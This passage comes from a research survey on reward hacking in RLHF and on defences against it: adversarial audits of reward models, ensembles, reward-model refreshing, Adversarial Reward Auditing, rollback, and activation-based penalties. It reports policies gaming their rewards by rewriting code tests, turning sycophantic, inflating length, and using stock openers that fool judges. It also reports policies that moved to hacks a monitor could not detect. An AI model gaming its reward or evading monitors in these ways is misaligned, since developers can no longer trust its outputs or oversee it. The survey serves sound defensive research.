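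Even this partial robustness helped in reinforcement learning. With a weak KL penalty, a judge preferred policies trained against the repaired 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 46% of comparisons and policies trained against the original in about 43%. With a penalty twice as strong, the split was about 46% to 40%. The remaining comparisons were ties. Policies trained against the repaired reward models also stayed closer to the starting policy. These gains are modest, and the researchers did not track gold reward through the runs, so some of the improvement could come from a generally better reward model.

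An alternative to retraining is to edit the reward model directly. Its last layer usually computes the score as the inner product of a weight vector and the model's internal representation of the response. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and exploitative responses to estimate which directions in that representation are associated with known exploits, then removes the weight vector's component along those directions. On a test of 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of exploit, this edit worked better than fine-tuning. The method still needs examples of the exploit, so a search has to find them first.

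### Would an ordinary policy reach the same flaws?

An attack policy and an ordinary policy learn from different rewards, so they can learn to produce very different responses. Suppose both of Adv-RM's reward models give a good answer a score of 2. In ordinary training the answer earns 2, and the policy can learn to produce it instead of a rare flawed response that earns 1. Under Adv-RM's reward with λ = 10, the good answer earns −18, so it no longer displaces the flawed response. This would help explain why Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt where ordinary overoptimization almost always failed. It also means many of the flaws Adv-RM finds might not surface in a real run.

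An ordinary policy is probably even less likely to reach TOMPA's gibberish. It has almost no chance of writing it in a single attempt, and it could learn to do so gradually only if the intermediate steps were rewarded. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from one attack to 1,792 tokens, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7, well below the average for GPT-5's answers. A policy that produced most of the pattern would therefore score lower than one that wrote a good answer. This test only shortened finished attacks, so a policy might still reach the gibberish by another route.

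A search can also miss a flaw that an ordinary policy finds easily. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the answer. They used the reward model's gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution to a competition mathematics problem when added to it. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against two of these reward models.

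| Reward model | Score of flawed solutions | Score with the best 100 added tokens | Reward reached by an ordinary policy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | At most 4% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

The search made the Qwen model look robust, yet the policy reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps. It answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The Qwen model scores a response by its worst step, so this sentence scores well because it contains no mistake. The search missed this flaw because it could only add text to a flawed solution, whose wrong steps would still lower the score, while the policy could leave the solution out.

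The search exposed the Skywork model's weakness but did not show how the policy would exploit it. The tokens it added were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", while the policy wrote elaborate, mistaken reasoning. Rephrasing the policy's answers without changing their mathematics removed 43% of its gain in reward, which means that much of the gain came from style.

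Retraining may help even when the attack and the policy would find different flaws. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM, a simpler method that adds responses written for unrelated prompts to the training data. RRM also made policy training more stable, though less so than Adv-RM. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model to give low scores to irrelevant or strange text in general, rather than from correcting particular errors.

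To decide which flaws need attention first, developers can use exposure to rank the patterns the search finds, as Lyu and colleagues did with the patterns they planted.

### What if both reward models share an error?

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if both reward models overrate it. Its reward even steers the attack policy away from such responses. If both models give a worthless response a score of 3 and λ = 10, the attack policy's reward is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27, which is lower than its reward for an average response.

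Two of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested show how this could matter. One accepts "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The other, the model it was fine-tuned from, accepts them on 13% and 37%. Suppose developers attacked the fine-tuned judge, used the original as the second model, and applied the formula to these acceptance rates with λ = 10. The reward would be 0.63 − 1.3 = −0.67 for "{" and 0.61 − 3.7 = −3.09 for "Thought process:". Ordinary attempts at hard problems would get −1.8 if both judges accepted 20% of them. The attack policy would therefore learn to write "{" and avoid "Thought process:", although the fine-tuned judge accepts both about equally often.

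In the experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues trained both reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. This was enough to make them disagree about many bad responses, since the attack succeeded on every prompt. But both models may share errors caused by gaps in those comparisons, and the same could be true of Anthropic's two preference models. Ensembles of reward models used as a defence during training have the same weakness.

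A second reward model built by another developer from other data should share fewer errors, but stock openers have fooled judges from several developers. REFORM and TOMPA avoid this problem by replacing the second model with a policy that writes bad answers or a rule that scrambles good ones, which limits the kinds of flaws they can find. For mathematics, developers could instead use a rule that checks the final answer. The attack would then find wrong answers that the judge accepts, even if every other judge accepts them too.

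### When the attack stops working

When an attack finds no flaws in a reward model, the model may be sound, or the attack may have missed its flaws. Adv-RM's result after two rounds fits either explanation. If the attack fails on all 128 test prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but that figure applies only to the same attack. The harm from adding more pairs suggests that Adv-RM keeps finding variations on a few patterns, which a reward model can learn to recognise while keeping other errors. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired reward models against standard attacks.

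The size of the search also matters. Tamber and colleagues let each editing attack score up to 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. With smaller limits, the same reward models looked misleadingly robust. *ARES* (2026), which searches for prompts on which both the policy and the reward model fail, stops after a set number of failures or attempts. Reaching the attempt limit shows only that failures are hard for that search to find.

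An attack policy trained with reinforcement learning can take many steps to find a flaw, just as an ordinary policy can. Huang and colleagues' policy trained for about 450 steps before it visibly exploited its judge. An attack that stopped after 400 steps could have missed the same flaw, although the search should be faster when good answers don't compete with exploits.

Some methods keep the attack going throughout the reward model's training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to turn correct solution steps into wrong ones while a reward model learns to spot them. The attacking model earns 1 if a wrong step passes, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from the current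 attacking model and its earlier versions, so that the reward model still detects old attacks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that trains a separate detector against the attack policy and leaves the reward model frozen.

Juneja and colleagues prove that under certain conditions their contest converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They do not claim that training neural networks this way reaches it. Even at equilibrium, the reward model is not guaranteed to withstand every attack, because a KL penalty discourages the attacking model from moving away from its starting version, and an attack without that penalty could still succeed. In their tests, the reward model raised the accuracy of the models it guided by an average of 3.4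 percentage points over the strongest alternative. It chose among at most five candidates for each step, which applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning would.

Running a different kind of attack from scratch on the retrained reward model would test it better than repeating the attack that supplied the training data. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend a trial run of ordinary reinforcement learning before relying on a reward model. A 100-step trial would have exposed the flaw that their search missed in the Qwen model, as long as the developers checked the answers as well as the reward.

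## What limits the damage from flaws no audit found?

Once training starts, developers can still reduce the reward a policy gets from exploiting a hidden flaw, correct the reward model, or return to an earlier version of the policy. Combining several reward models can help before anyone has noticed the flaw, but most other defences work only once the policy exploits it often enough for developers to detect.

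### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one model overrates should get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple λ of the scores' variance from the average.

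Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give a good output 0.8. A flawed output gets 5 from each model it fools and 0 from the others:

| Rule | Good output | Flawed output that fools one model | Flawed output that fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 0.8 | −1.0 | 5 |

Averaging still favours the output that one model overrates, while the more cautious rules reject it. No rule helps when all five models overrate an output.

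Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-N sampling, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization even at 12,500 samples, but averaging failed to prevent it when labels were flipped. In PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward a lot.

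Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used human comparisons and pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, so that the reward models built on them would differ more. In best-of-N sampling of summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single reward models.

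Even the more varied ensemble had errors shared by all its members. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in one set of comparisons, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The researchers' explanation is that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, so their scores agree where the ensemble should show uncertainty. These were ordinary biases, since lists and long summaries were common from the start, but the same explanation applies to dormant flaws.

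Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors cost. If J judges have errors of equal variance with average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. They estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that the whole ensemble shares.

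Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal errors that all its members share. If every member overrates an output by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the output were 2 points better and rated correctly, so distinguishing the two cases requires a check from outside the ensemble.

More elaborate ways of combining scores have not solved this. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school arithmetic problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems. Five other rules for combining the scores gave between 7.5% and 10.8%, and the differences were within the margin of error. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The test was hard because the answers came from a small model that rarely solved these problems.

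Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β log( average of exp(−rᵢ / β) ),

where rᵢ is the score from reward model i. A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. For the output that fools one model in five, the combined score is 0.82 at β = 10, 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. For the output that fools all five, it is 5 at every β. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2β. With only five reward models, though, the typical error in estimating that variance is about 71%.

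An ensemble can also fail during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but the policy still collapsed late in training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on school arithmetic fell.

Whether an ensemble stops a particular exploit depends on which of its judges accept it. Suppose an answer had to satisfy both Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge and the model it was fine-tuned from. A lone "{" would then pass on at most 13% of problems. On hard problems, where ordinary attempts pass about 20% of the time, switching to "{" would lower the policy's reward. But "Thought process:" could still pass on up to 37%, so the policy might exploit that instead.

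Another approach penalises unfamiliar outputs without relying on disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers an output's reward more the further it lies from the starting policy's typical outputs in the reward model's internal representation. This could catch a dormant flaw that every reward model shares but, like the penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*, it could also reject rare good answers.

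### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. A pattern that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs will probably be absent from the first 1,000 comparisons. If training raises its share to 20%, about 320 of the next 1,000 comparisons will pair an output that has the pattern with one that doesn't. If annotators mark the pattern down, the reward model will have plenty of examples to learn from. This correction comes only after the policy has started exploiting the flaw, and it depends on annotators recognising that the pattern is bad.

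Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy cannot fully replace collecting them from later policies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on the outputs it was trained on. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, that fit may be wrong for a later policy's outputs.

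*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of refreshing the reward model. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. In each round, they labelled new outputs for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold reward became negative once KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive at high divergence. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

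Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using only the latest comparisons could let old flaws return, because patterns the policy has stopped producing no longer appear in them. But the researchers did not track individual flaws, and the amount of data may explain most of the difference. When they trained on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone.

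*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Here too, retraining the reward model on exploits found during a run did not prevent further hacking, and the model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding newly discovered penalties to the reward throughout the run allowed longer training and produced better responses, but this method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the policy's outputs.

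An exploit can also survive a patch by changing form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations of societies that keep patching loopholes in their rules. Over 100 rounds, policies often kept the same exploit but adapted it to the wording of the patches. The patches were new constraints, not retrained reward models, but a reward model could similarly learn to reject the wording of an exploit without detecting the exploit itself.

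Updating the reward model throughout training can prevent a collapse without improving the policy much. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a fixed reward model fell from a peak of 58% to below 52% on a mathematics test around step 120, as its reward approached the maximum. A policy trained with a continually updated reward model finished at 58.05%.

The source of the new labels matters. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's outputs, using the reward model's own scores instead of new human judgements to sort those outputs into good and bad examples. This could make a dormant flaw worse, since an overrated output would count as a good example.

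### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), by Beigi and colleagues, uses an attack on the reward model to build a defence for the real training run. An attack policy called the Hacker searches for outputs that a frozen reward model overrates. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of each output and estimates the probability A that its quality is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

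R + 0.5 · log A,

minus a KL penalty, where R is the reward model's score. An output that the Auditor considers 1% likely to be genuine therefore loses 2.3 points, so the Hacker has to find exploits that the Auditor does not recognise.

The Auditor's examples of genuine quality are responses that people preferred and that also passed a check specific to the task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs are good, so the researchers filter them with a suspicion score:

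S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the output outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the output matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal representation. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's output 4, so that G = 2. If C = 0.9, the suspicion score is 0.2. If C = 0.1, it is 1.8, because the output got its extra reward in an unusual way.

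The Auditor also trains on stored outputs that had fooled it earlier, so that it does not forget old exploits. In the real run, the researchers freeze it and give the policy

R · A^γ,

with γ = 2 for sycophancy and length and γ = 3 for code. Among outputs to which the reward model gave similarly high scores, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, outputs at those averages would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. This works only if rewards are positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

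Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three known problems: abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees, writing overlong responses, and passing visible code tests without solving the task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
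| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness while almost eliminating its increase in sycophancy. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker outputs, which means much of the benefit came from the Auditor. Two other models gave similar results.

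Exploitation spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed code tests 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%. The researchers also tested whether an Auditor trained on one problem would protect against the others:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
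| No Auditor (PPO) | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Protection transferred well between sycophancy and length, but the evidence for transfer to or from code is weak. Judging by the starting rates, this experiment appears to have used Llama 2 7B. For that model, PPO with a KL penalty and no Auditor gave 57.6% sycophancy, a length of 271 tokens and 47.9% code gaming. ARA's real run also includes a KL penalty, which could explain most of the apparent transfer involving code.

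None of the three problems was fully dormant, since even the starting policy gamed code tests about 4% of the time. The Auditor's protection against rarer flaws depends on the Hacker finding them or similar ones. The Auditor also misclassified roughly 4–9% of high-scoring outputs, and a policy could learn to concentrate on the exploits it misses. Beigi and colleagues add that ARA may not catch failures caused by the preference data and that it requires access to the reward model's internals.

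### Early stopping and rollback

Early stopping ends a run before gold reward falls too far, and rollback returns a damaged policy to an earlier checkpoint. Both need a trusted check of quality, because the proxy reward does not reveal the damage. The check has to be frequent, because outputs that exploit a flaw can quickly become common once they are no longer rare.

One stopping point may not suit every flaw. In Beigi and colleagues' PPO runs, code performance collapsed early and abruptly, while sycophancy did visible harm only after long training. Stopping early enough to protect the code results would have prevented later progress elsewhere.

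Rollback alone may only postpone the problem. Suppose developers return to a checkpoint where 1% of outputs exploit the flaw, which they might easily overlook. If the rate started at 1 in 1,000 and the reward stays the same, the two-output example implies that the rate will reach half in about a ninth of the time it took before. Developers therefore also need to correct the reward or the environment, as Anthropic did after its three-day rollback.

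Training a damaged policy further is risky even with a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. By then its outputs had become less varied, so training had less to reinforce. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable option, but it discarded useful learning. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights improved results steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs.

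Repairs during a run can work when developers understand the fault. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of tasks. Its judge penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, and reward on one group of tasks repeatedly collapsed. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made a malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270.

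*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method meant to reject harmful experiences before the agent learns from them. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the method trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, and keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score. If that estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects every experience that would reduce true performance by more than 2ε.

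In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one task, a robot arm could earn a 50-point bonus by staying in a small region for 15 frames. Random movements rarely triggered the bonus, so the flaw was close to dormant, and data from those movements was enough to teach the agent what normal reward looked like. The method needs such hack-free data at the start. It would also take a lot of compute with a large language model, because it trains two copies to judge one experience.

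### Using the policy's internal representations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use the policy's internal activity to decide which outputs should get less reward. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed mainly in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference between the policy's activations on the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. They then trained small models on programming problems in an environment that let the policy rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other outputs with an AUROC of 0.97.

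Their method measures each output's activity along this direction and compares it with the rest of its GRPO group. With z as the number of standard deviations above the group's average, an output with a positive z gets

reward × (1 − α · σ(z)).

At their chosen α = 2, this turns the reward negative for every output above the average, because σ(z) is above one half whenever z is positive. For example, the full reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6 at z = 1.

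| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama 3.2 3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Removing the direction while generating outputs | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a separate judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Penalty based on the direction | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

The researchers measured problem solving without access to the tests, so hacking could not inflate the results. The penalty can also punish correct solutions, but when they trained Phi-4-mini in an environment where hacking was impossible, it solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

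Using easier problems sometimes prevented hacking, even with no penalty for it. Phi-4-mini first tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and turned to solving the problems. It later returned to hacking on a mix of medium and hard problems, but kept solving them on a mix of easy and medium ones. Limiting how many correct solutions counted towards each update brought hacking back sooner. This supports the idea that good answers can keep a policy from exploiting a flaw, as long as it finds enough of them.

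Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training or training with hacking, but they checked only runs without the penalty. Training against a monitor can teach a policy to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detectable hacks led policies to adopt undetectable ones.
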